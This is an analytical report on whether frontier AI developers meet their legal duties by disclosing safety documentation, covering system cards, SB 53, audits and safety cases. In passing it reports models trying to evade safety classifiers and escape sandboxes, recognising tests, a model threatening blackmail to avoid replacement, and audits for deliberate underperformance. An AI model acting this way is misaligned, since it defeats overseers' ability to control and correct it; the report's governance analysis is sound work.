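# Whether disclosing safety documentation satisfies a frontier AI developer's legal duties

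## Safety documents, regulatory review and the three kinds of duty

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Statutes usually define these developers by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue. The companies document the dangers of their own products extensively. They publish test results when they release a model, maintain public policies on how they manage risk, and send further material to governments. Much of this began as voluntary practice, but laws in California and the European Union now require a good part of it.

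A developer that has told the regulator and the public everything important it knows about a model's risks may still have a legal duty to reduce those risks, hold the model back, or compensate the people the model harms. Whether it does depends on which kind of duty is at issue and on what the regulator does with the documents.

### What a developer writes down, and who receives it

Most readers will have seen a *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, test results, known risks and safeguards. A *safety framework* is a standing document that sets out which risks the developer tests for, which results trigger safeguards, and what those safeguards are. Because the developer's commitments are in the framework, a reader with only the card cannot tell whether the developer kept them.

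Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy for potentially catastrophic risks and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that records how it meets its obligations under California and EU rules. It also publishes a periodic Risk Report covering all its models, and each new system card explains how the new model changes that overall risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes its case in a chain of numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report also has a section on what Anthropic redacts.

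Developers send other safety documents to government offices. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation nonprofit METR, describes the main ones. Under California's SB 53, large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their *internal* use of models, and they also report critical safety incidents to that office. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice submit a Model Report to the AI Office, justifying their decision to release a model.

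"Full disclosure" is ambiguous unless it specifies who receives the information. There are decent reasons not to publish everything. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, favors giving some information to the general public and reserving sensitive information for groups that can protect it, including government. A developer could therefore be completely open with a regulator while publishing little, or publish a long public card without having given a regulator the test log it needs.

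This report uses *primary safety facts* to mean the facts a reviewer would need to judge a model's risk independently: results, test conditions, failures, incidents and known gaps in safeguards. The term excludes a developer's conclusion that a model is safe enough. It has no statutory standing.

### From model cards to statutes

The system card descends from the model card, a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. They were concerned about bias. Commercial face recognition made more errors on darker-skinned women, and outsiders discovered this only after the products were in use. A model card would report performance by group, along with the model's intended uses, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats.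 The paper included two worked examples, a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments.

The proposal's section on out-of-scope uses was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model might use the card "to pursue remedies", so they expected the documentation to help claimants at least sometimes. They also said that companies should not have to reveal proprietary training techniques in a card, a reservation that companies still make.

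The word "system" in "system card" came from Meta, which argued in February 2022 that a card for a single model covers too little of a product in which several models work together. OpenAI similarly told NTIA that a system's effects depend on usage policies, access controls and abuse monitoring as well as on the model. That is why so much of a present-day card is about safeguards.

OpenAI attached a system card to its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023 but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction. Meta broke down LLaMA's training data by source, but described LLaMA 2's only as a new mix of publicly available material. NTIA concluded that such differences hinder comparison and make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". If a voluntary document omits a test result, the company may not have run the test, or may have run it and left out an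 unfavorable result.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and, when it deploys a new model, a transparency report; a system card can serve as that report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The publications may look much as they did before the statute, but a statement in them can now expose the company to a penalty.

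### Inside one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, runs to more than 190 pages. It begins with a summary and a short account of the training, followed by the catastrophic-risk evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Later chapters cover cyber capabilities, safeguards, the model's behavior as an agent (software that carries out tasks by itself), alignment (whether the model's conduct fits the values its makers intended) and the model's possible welfare. The capabilities and alignment chapters take up about forty pages each, and the catastrophic-risk evaluations about twenty. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran others.

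Within all this, three sorts of statement do the legal work, and they differ in how far an outsider could prove them wrong.

A *result* is a report of something that happened. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model occasionally trying to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests or outputs), and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That claim is checkable, but a reviewer would also want to know how many completions were monitored and what the monitor could miss. In a million completions, a rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly a hundred such events.

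A system card that gives a test result without its context can be a poor guide to a model's behavior. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this later Anthropic model used credentials or files from outside its sandbox (the sealed environment in which it works) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The 3.1% figure is more reassuring given that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox and that most of the roughly 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping it. But the new model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

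A *threshold judgment* places the model above or below a line in the framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy has two such lines for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it admits that it is hard to be certain, and determines that the model does not cross CB-2.

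On the automated tests for CB-2, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. But Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field, and concluded from the comparison that Opus 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an inference from several kinds of evidence, and a competent reader with the same evidence could reach a different one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it holds its CB-2 judgment on those models "with some uncertainty". Outsiders do contest such judgments. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later card, disputes Anthropic's judgment on one of its autonomy thresholds.

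Finally, the *statement of remaining risk* gives the developer's view of the risk left once the safeguards are in place. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists its protections for Opus 5, including real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty and security against model theft. It judges the remaining risk of catastrophe from these weapons to be "low but still not negligible" and refers the reader to its Risk Report for the reasons.

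Statements of this last sort go out of date quickly. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic put the model's alignment risk at "very low". Thirty-nine days later, in the September 1 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its assessment had risen to "low", because recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anyone who argues that disclosure satisfies a duty therefore has to specify the date as of which it does so.

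### Disclosure, accuracy and conduct

A *disclosure duty* is a duty to publish or hand over specified information. An *accuracy duty* is a duty not to make false or misleading statements, including by omission. A *conduct duty* is a duty to act on the risk by reducing it, following one's own framework, or withholding a model. SB 53 contains all three. Under its penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen reprint, the state can fine a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, or breaks its own framework.

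The evidence needed to show a breach differs by duty. For disclosure, an official with a checklist can see whether the document exists and covers the listed topics. For accuracy, someone has to compare the document with the facts, most of which are held by the company. Even a careful developer makes mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a day later it removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of an outside evaluator's findings to match the latest version of the evaluator's report. Those errors were visible and quick to fix, but a misleading omission is harder to find because nothing on the page looks wrong.

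A developer's conduct is separate from the document that describes it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from sandboxed research to use by staff to public deployment. It also says that the company has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The post discloses these measures, but holding back the model is conduct, and OpenAI could have done it without publishing anything.

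### Receiving, checking and deciding

Regulatory review can mean any process in which a public body examines a model or its documents, and what these bodies do varies widely. In the weakest kind of review, the body only receives and files documents, such as summaries. It learns something from them and may be able to act later, but it has not tested any of their claims.

A stronger form of review checks the developer's claims, which requires access to the model or the underlying records, and people who know how to use them. Ziosi describes SB 53 as based on the idea that companies disclose and government bodies can verify what they claim. The same report says that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, so the power to verify has come somewhat before the capacity to do it. Outsiders also test models by arrangement with the developer, as they did for Opus 5. A tester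 who shares findings with the developer has checked some aspect of the model but has not, by doing so, decided whether it is released.

In the strongest form of review, a public body decides whether a model can be released. Anthropic has proposed a version of this to US lawmakers. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the company's draft would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. It would also let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control. The proposal is not law, but its drafters evidently thought publication and outside evaluation were not enough, since they added the power to block.

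### An invented developer

Larkfield, a fictional company, has a new model called L-3. Under Larkfield's published framework, if a model answers more than 20% of a set of hard virology questions correctly, the company will release it only behind a filter that stops at least 95% of dangerous requests, whether they come in a single message or build up over a long conversation. L-3 scores 31%. The filter stops 97% of dangerous requests that come in a single message, but only 70% of those that build up over a long conversation. Larkfield releases the model anyway.

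On release day, the developer publishes a system card with an entry under every heading the law lists, including a summary of its safeguards. It also files on time with the state office. In the card, the developer reports that the filter "stopped 97% of dangerous requests in our tests" but does not mention the long conversations.

If the law requires only a summary under each heading, Larkfield has met its disclosure duty. But it has breached its accuracy duty, because its figure for single messages, though true, is misleading about the filter. It has also breached its conduct duty, because its own framework ruled out the release.

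If Larkfield honestly reports the 70% figure in the card, the accuracy problem disappears. The conduct problem remains, because disclosure does not change the filter, and the printed figure makes that problem much easier to prove.

Suppose Larkfield had never mentioned 95% in its framework and had promised only "appropriate safeguards", while the model, the filter and the danger stayed the same. It would then be difficult, if not impossible, to show that Larkfield had breached a conduct duty to follow its own framework. Such a law is only as strict as the promises companies choose to make, which gives them some reason to promise less. Whether Larkfield still has any duty then depends on law outside the framework, such as a statutory duty to reduce risk or the general duty of care in injury law.

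The strength of review matters too. An office that only receives documents would file the misleading card without learning that it was misleading. A body that checks them might run its own long conversations and find the 70% figure. But unless it can also stop a release, L-3 stays on the market even though the gap is known.

### The question in its parts

Whether disclosure satisfies a developer's duties depends partly on what the reviewing office does with the documents. If the office only receives them, a complete and timely filing is almost by definition all the developer has to do in the review. If officials check the documents, the developer may also have to answer questions or give access to the model. If officials decide whether the model can be released, the documents are evidence for that decision, which can go against the developer.

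Another kind of duty is the wider duty of safety, which may continue after the review has closed. The developer may still have to follow its framework, reduce a risk it has described, or respond to an incident that nobody foresaw when it filed the documents.

Disclosure could also affect later claims by people who say that a disclosure misled them or that a model injured them. A clear warning may weaken a *failure-to-warn claim*, a lawsuit alleging that a product was defective because its maker did not adequately warn of a risk. But the same warning is written proof that the maker knew of the risk. Barring such claims altogether would normally require a further legal rule, such as a *safe harbor*, which shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions, or *preemption*, by which federal law displaces state law, including state injury claims.

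A developer can meet one of these duties and breach another. If Larkfield honestly reported the 70% in its card, it would pass a review that only receives documents. It would still be in breach of its own framework, and if L-3 then helped someone do serious harm, the people harmed could use that card as evidence in court.

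## The case that full disclosure is enough

Suppose the version of Larkfield whose framework promises only "appropriate safeguards" gives the authority the virology score, both filter figures and the test logs. It also tells the authority that nobody at the company knows how to close the gap in long conversations. The authority reads all of it and lets L-3 go on sale. A defender of disclosure would say that Larkfield has met its legal duties.

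The claim that full disclosure is enough could mean two things. On the *limited claim*, disclosure ends Larkfield's duty within the review, and the authority cannot later fault Larkfield for the outcome. On the *strong claim*, disclosure ends every duty Larkfield had about the disclosed risks, including its duty of care to people L-3 might injure. The arguments for disclosure are good, but most support only the limited claim.

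### Missing information and rules that go stale

A regulator can fine companies, write rules and sometimes stop a sale, but it usually cannot see what happens inside a laboratory. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) lists an accurate understanding of what is being regulated as the first requirement of effective regulation, and treats transparency about companies' operations as a key way to get it. Ziosi calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective policies by acting early or leave society exposed by waiting. Disclosure is attractive here because the evidence is useful either way, and if the models turn out safer than people feared, developers will only have done some extra paperwork.

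The argument from missing information also implies that the developer needs no separate duty to act on what it discloses. Once the developer hands over its results, test conditions and failures, the authority knows what the developer knows and can use its existing powers to order the same action.

Disclosure works only for facts the developer has. Larkfield cannot disclose the results of a test it never ran, and if its testing was shallow, even a complete file will leave the authority knowing as little as the company does. So the argument also depends on a duty to test, which is already a modest conduct duty.

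Fixed rules of conduct also age badly. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. Goldman's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025) reported that OpenAI made a similar point about its own tests that spring, saying that older tests stop showing meaningful differences between models as the models improve. If a legislature had copied Larkfield's 20% virology threshold into a statute, every new model might soon score above 20%, and the threshold would no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. A duty to report results is easier to keep current, because the developer can switch to a harder test and report those results instead.

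But this objection applies to rules that set a specific test or number. The general duty of care in injury law requires a company to do what a reasonable company would have done, and that duty still applies when a benchmark becomes outdated.

### Who answers for the decision

Suppose the authority tells Larkfield that it has seen the 70% figure and that the company may sell the model. It would be unfair for the authority to penalize Larkfield later for selling a model with a 70% filter. The authority's job is to weigh the public's interests, and Larkfield is poorly placed to overrule it because Larkfield profits from the release. If the decision turns out badly, the authority should be held responsible.

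This is persuasive for what the review covered, but only if somebody made a decision. An office that only receives documents has approved nothing, so a developer cannot treat its silence as permission. That is a problem for the view as a whole, because the arguments about missing information and stale rules favor a light system in which companies publish and officials mostly read, while the argument about responsibility works only where officials can refuse permission.

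### The argument from candor

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a 120-page system card describing a test set in a fictional company. Testers gave the model access to emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to expose the engineer. Anthropic had designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and using manipulation, but the headlines were about blackmail, and some critics said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought it likely that other developers would disclose less to avoid similar publicity. If bad publicity can discourage disclosure, legal penalties presumably can too.

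The evidence for this effect is weak. Goldman's examples of reticence are OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card and Google's late, sparse card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both came before the backlash, so the companies must have had other reasons. Anthropic didn't cut back on disclosure either, and its card for Opus 5, fourteen months later, was even longer.

In a more worrying version, companies cut back on testing. One reader raised this concern in a comment on *American government takes down Claude Fable*, a post about the US export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June 2026. The reader argued that laboratories now had an incentive to underreport capabilities or to "under-test in the first place", since they can't report what they never looked for. The order apparently followed a jailbreak that Amazon found, so it is an imperfect example of a company being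 punished for its own candor. Another commenter hoped instead that companies would now carry the burden of proving their models safe.

A regulator can punish the risk without punishing the report, but Larkfield may not see much difference. If it is fined for selling a model with a 70% filter, and the authority knew about the 70% only because Larkfield measured it, the easiest way to avoid another fine is to stop measuring. A law can counter this by requiring the long-conversation test and penalizing concealment more heavily than the gap itself, but that helps only if somebody can catch the concealment. The candor argument is therefore a serious reason to design penalties carefully, but it does not show that Larkfield owes nothing to a person whom L-3 helps to injure.

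### What environmental review requires

American environmental law contains an unusually clear example of a duty to investigate and disclose. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before taking a major action. The statement must cover the action's likely effects, its alternatives, and any unavoidable harm. The key case here is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

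In 1978 a company called Methow Recreation applied for a permit to develop a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service prepared a study of almost 150 pages that compared five levels of development, from none to a 16-lift ski area. The main problems were expected to come from new building outside the resort, which would add wood smoke to the valley and reduce the winter range of mule deer. The study listed steps that might reduce these effects, though only state or local governments could take many of them. Four organizations sued, and a federal appeals court held that the Forest Service needed a developed plan for reducing the harm before it could grant the permit.

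The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that NEPA prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" agency action. The Forest Service had to discuss in reasonable detail how the harm could be reduced, but it did not have to adopt any of those measures. It could have approved the resort without violating NEPA after following the required procedures, even if that meant losing the entire mule deer herd.

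In May 2025, the Court reaffirmed this reading in a case about a proposal before the federal Surface Transportation Board. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), the majority called NEPA a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". It also told courts to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and content of their impact statements.

The duty in *Robertson* belonged to the Forest Service, so the case helps defenders of disclosure less than it first appears to. The agency had met its obligation to study the project, but that did not free Methow Recreation from any obligation. Even with a permit, the company could not start building until the agency had carried out a further environmental analysis and approved its master plan. If Larkfield were in the resort company's place, a law like NEPA would protect the *authority's* decision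 to let L-3 go on sale, however unwise, but it would not determine what Larkfield owes anyone else.

Other laws that apply alongside NEPA do restrict conduct. In *Robertson* the justices gave the example of the Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to ensure that what they authorize is not likely to jeopardize a protected species. The 2025 opinion, excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), likewise contrasts NEPA with the clean air and clean water statutes. An agency can therefore write a flawless impact statement and still have no lawful way to proceed. This matches almost exactly the limited claim that an agency's other duties continue after it has met its duty to inform.

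### What securities law leaves to the buyer

Federal securities law is a closer fit for the strong claim, because the duty to disclose falls on the company. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public generally files a registration statement describing its business, management and finances. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may examine the filing for compliance, but it does not judge whether the shares are a good investment, which is a matter for "investors, not the government". Congress had an alternative, a Senate-approved proposal under which the federal government would choose which companies could issue securities, based on the merits of the business (Platt 2024, *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure*).

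A company with terrible prospects can sell its shares as long as it discloses them honestly. The SEC says investors who lose money have important recovery rights if they can prove the disclosure was incomplete or inaccurate. An investor who read an accurate warning and bought anyway has no such claim.

The theory is that information changes behavior without a government order. Congressional Research Service's *SEC Securities Disclosure* links it to Louis Brandeis's remark that sunlight is the best of disinfectants, and says that disclosure lets markets price risk and deter fraud. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit*, an essay critical of the theory, traces the same idea through environmental and consumer law. Under this theory, customers and investors leave, stakeholders press for reform, and companies behave better to protect their reputations.

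The analogy fails because the person who bears the loss may have had no choice about the risk. An investor can refuse a share or offer less for it, and Larkfield's customers can decline to buy L-3. But a patient whose hospital loses its computers in a cyberattack that L-3 made possible had no say in whether the attacker bought it. Perhaps a public authority could accept the risk on everyone's behalf. That may be reasonable, but the authority would have to judge whether the risk is worth taking, and the 1933 Act was designed to work without an authority that makes such judgments.

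The strong claim would also weaken the market pressure that is supposed to make disclosure work. Investors would value Larkfield less if they expected it to pay for the damage its model caused. If disclosure ended Larkfield's duties to injured people, it would not have to pay, and investors would have much less reason to care about the 70% figure. In any case, investors and regulators read for different purposes. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that investors want to know about a company's financial position and governments about its effects on society, and that a single report will not satisfy everyone.

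Securities regulation is the standard example of regulation by disclosure, but almost from the beginning, in the 1930s, officials did more than collect filings. Under the statute, a registration statement took effect automatically after twenty days unless the agency began formal proceedings over a material misstatement or omission. According to Platt, officials in practice reviewed the statements and demanded revisions before sales could go ahead. He says Baldwin Bane, a mid-level official, built this system in defiance of the statute.

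### Who holds the view

People defend disclosure as the right amount of regulation for now, but no prominent developer, official or scholar appears to argue that disclosing safety documentation is enough to satisfy a frontier developer's legal duties.

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal was of this kind. It would have applied only to the largest developers, with possible cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each developer would publish a framework for assessing and mitigating unreasonable risks, certify that it was complying, and publish a system card when it deployed a model. The violation the proposal spelled out was lying about compliance. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) called transparency mandates a "light-touch" approach, at a time when the Trump administration had little interest in strict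 rules.

The proposal mostly covers disclosure and accuracy, with very little about conduct. But Anthropic presented it as an interim measure while industry and government agreed on standards, a process it thought could take months to years. It also expected the published documents to help policymakers decide whether they needed to regulate further. Anthropic gave a related reason for endorsing SB 53, praising the bill for requiring strong safety practices while leaving developers flexibility in how they implement them.

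Eleven months after the proposal, Anthropic (2026) went well beyond it in its *Advanced AI Framework*, writing that "transparency alone is not sufficient" and asking, as in its draft bill, for outside evaluation and a way to stop dangerous releases. It added that complying with a federal regime should not in itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law, which directly contradicts the strong claim.

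Supporters of California's approach are similarly cautious. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first outlined that approach, argues that public transparency makes accountability much more likely but concedes that it guarantees neither accountability nor redress. The report also discusses the charge of "transparency washing", meaning openness that takes the place of real improvement. The Carnegie paper by Ziosi et al. calls SB 53 a critical first step and would let companies design their own safety practices, but only alongside public verification. The Carnegie team is hardly hostile to developers, as one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

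## The case that disclosure must be checked and acted on

Critics of the disclosure view ask for two things, and a critic can want one without the other. The milder demand is verification, in which someone outside the company tests whether its safety claims are true. The stronger is a conduct duty, which requires the company to act on the risks it reports. If Larkfield tells the authority honestly about its 70% filter and then sells L-3 anyway, verification will only confirm that Larkfield told the truth, so a critic who thinks the sale itself was wrong needs a conduct duty.

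### What the tobacco companies knew

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, states that "transparency alone is insufficient." Its main evidence is the history of cigarettes. By the 1950s, independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they supported research bodies that would call for more studies. South Dakota had considered a skull and crossbones as a warning, but when the federal government first required a warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, the companies successfully lobbied to keep it to a single line.

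Much of the tobacco history concerns concealment, so it supports a disclosure duty at least as well as it supports verification. A defender of disclosure could fairly say that the tobacco companies never tried full disclosure. But the history also helps the critics, because the independent studies were public all along and the companies still made the question look open. Most readers could not test the competing claims themselves.

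The report draws the same lesson from energy companies, which modeled global warming quite accurately while telling the public that the science was uncertain. It does not suggest that AI developers share those companies' motives. It also predicts that developers who publish their safety practices and let outsiders verify them will face less litigation, though this prediction does not bind any court.

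### When the reader is an agency

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, examines loan papers, medical consent forms, contract terms and the warnings police give to suspects. It concludes that these disclosures mostly fail to inform people or improve their decisions. Lawmakers like disclosure because it is cheap and offends few people, and companies write whatever satisfies the mandate. Even when the disclosures are truthful, the people who receive them often don't read them, can't follow them, or have too many of them.

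Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing about ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices, not expert agencies. An agency's staff can read a 190-page system card and ask for the test logs. A borrower sees a mortgage form perhaps once a decade, whereas an agency sees every developer's filings and may notice what one company left out by comparing them.

The points about lawmakers and companies still apply when the reader is a government office rather than a borrower. A legislature can still pass a disclosure law to avoid a harder decision, and Larkfield can still write its documents just to satisfy the checklist. The reader's power matters as well as its expertise. A borrower who understands that a loan is bad can turn it down, but an office that only receives documents cannot turn anything down, so in that respect it is worse off than the borrower. The critique therefore applies almost fully to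 such an office, but much less to an agency that has specialists and can refuse a release.

### Four levels of audit

Most governments lack enough of those specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors supply the expertise. The auditors would get secure access to nonpublic information, check a developer's claims, and judge its practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, because an auditor who looks only at the flagship product could miss a riskier internal model with wider permissions.

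The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor does | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, queried from outside with safety filters on or off; an overview of safeguards; written statements from the company | Runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, tries some attacks, reads documents, interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment |
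| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents | Repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for models that underperform on purpose, checks that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model and its training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Monitors models and computing use continuously, reviews major decisions as they happen | Collusion among several parties; compromised monitoring tools or hardware |
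| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records across the company's hardware | Uses several independent teams, inspects sites at short notice, tests hardware for tampering, offers bounties to whistleblowers | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In the version of the example where Larkfield published the 97% figure but left out long conversations, an AAL-1 auditor might discover the gap by attacking the filter, but might equally run out of time, and would take most of what Larkfield's staff said on trust. An AAL-2 auditor would have a better chance, because the test logs would include a long-conversation test that the card omitted. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at this level to catch cherry-picked results, among other things. If Larkfield also had a second, unannounced model, finding it would probably take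 an AAL-3 audit.

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, though possible in 2027 with heavy investment. Even an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so the audits available now are better at finding carelessness than fraud.

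An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and generally just require companies to have some kind of safety policy. If Larkfield's policy promises "appropriate safeguards", an auditor could truthfully certify that the company has a policy and has documented its safeguards, even though the filter misses three in ten dangerous long conversations.

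### A duty to take reasonable care

California's legislature tried to supply a standard in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model if such a risk remained.

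The bill also required a lot of documentation, including a written safety protocol, but it directly rejected the view that disclosure satisfies a developer's legal duties. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have treated the quality of that protocol as relevant but not conclusive.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) recalls that OpenAI and other large technology companies had strongly opposed it, arguing that it would chill the AI economy. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored where people would use them, which could give the public a false sense of security. His objection concerns which models to cover and leaves open whether a developer of a covered model should owe more than disclosure.

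Injury law may already require more than disclosure. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even when a whole industry does less. Their example is a 1932 decision that faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver aboard. Tugboats commonly went without one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

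Suppose Larkfield could have closed most of its gap by capping conversations at ten messages, though this would have annoyed some customers. Publishing the 70% figure but leaving conversations uncapped would be like noting in a ship's log that the ship had no radio, which would be accurate but would not prevent the loss of the cargo.

Under a reasonable-care duty, a developer may not learn what "reasonable" meant until a court decides, possibly after a disaster. Fixed rules would be clearer, but they become outdated quickly in this field.

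### Making the developer prove it

One way to settle the dispute before release is to require a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries already use them. The developer has to show that the system is acceptably safe, so if its argument fails, the default is not to release the system.

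*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could make: that the model is incapable of the harm, that controls would prevent it, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisors judge the model safe.

Larkfield's top-level claim would be that releasing L-3 does not meaningfully raise the chance of someone making a dangerous virus. It can't easily argue that L-3 is incapable, because the model scored 31% on the virology test, above Larkfield's own threshold of 20%. It can't rely on the filter either, given the 70% figure. It would need another argument, perhaps that it will sell L-3 only to vetted laboratories, and evidence that the vetting works.

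With ordinary disclosure, the authority would have the same two numbers, but its staff would have to notice that together they amount to a problem, whereas a safety case requires Larkfield to explain why they don't. Anthropic's Risk Report, with its chain of numbered claims, already looks a bit like a safety case, but the law doesn't require anyone outside Anthropic to find it convincing before the company releases a model.

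The company writing the safety case wants a particular conclusion. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge even though procedures were formally correct. A safety case could overlook problems in the same way if no independent expert looks for flaws in it, so people who want a conduct duty usually want verification as well.

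### Cost, auditors and secrets

Cost is the least persuasive objection to audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and for the smallest of those, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. They could also afford the higher levels, which might cost several million dollars a year. Acting on what an auditor finds could cost far more. OpenAI has said that its stronger safeguards for training and evaluation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

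The shortage of auditors is more serious. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for expertise in everything from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. Few organizations have all of that. Audit firms are also much smaller than the companies they audit, so fear of lawsuits may lead them to turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, but that would take time, so a legislature that required deep audits of every developer now would mostly get shallow ones.

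Developers also worry about trade secrets, with some reason, since thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. But financial auditors routinely handle sensitive material, and AI auditors could work on company premises under nondisclosure agreements. They could give regulators the full report and the public a summary. Methods for testing a model without exposing it are less mature. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried one with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production.

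### False assurance

The most serious objection is that a bad audit can be worse than none, because people relax. Developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote one of the state's auditor laws, says evaluators have told her they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

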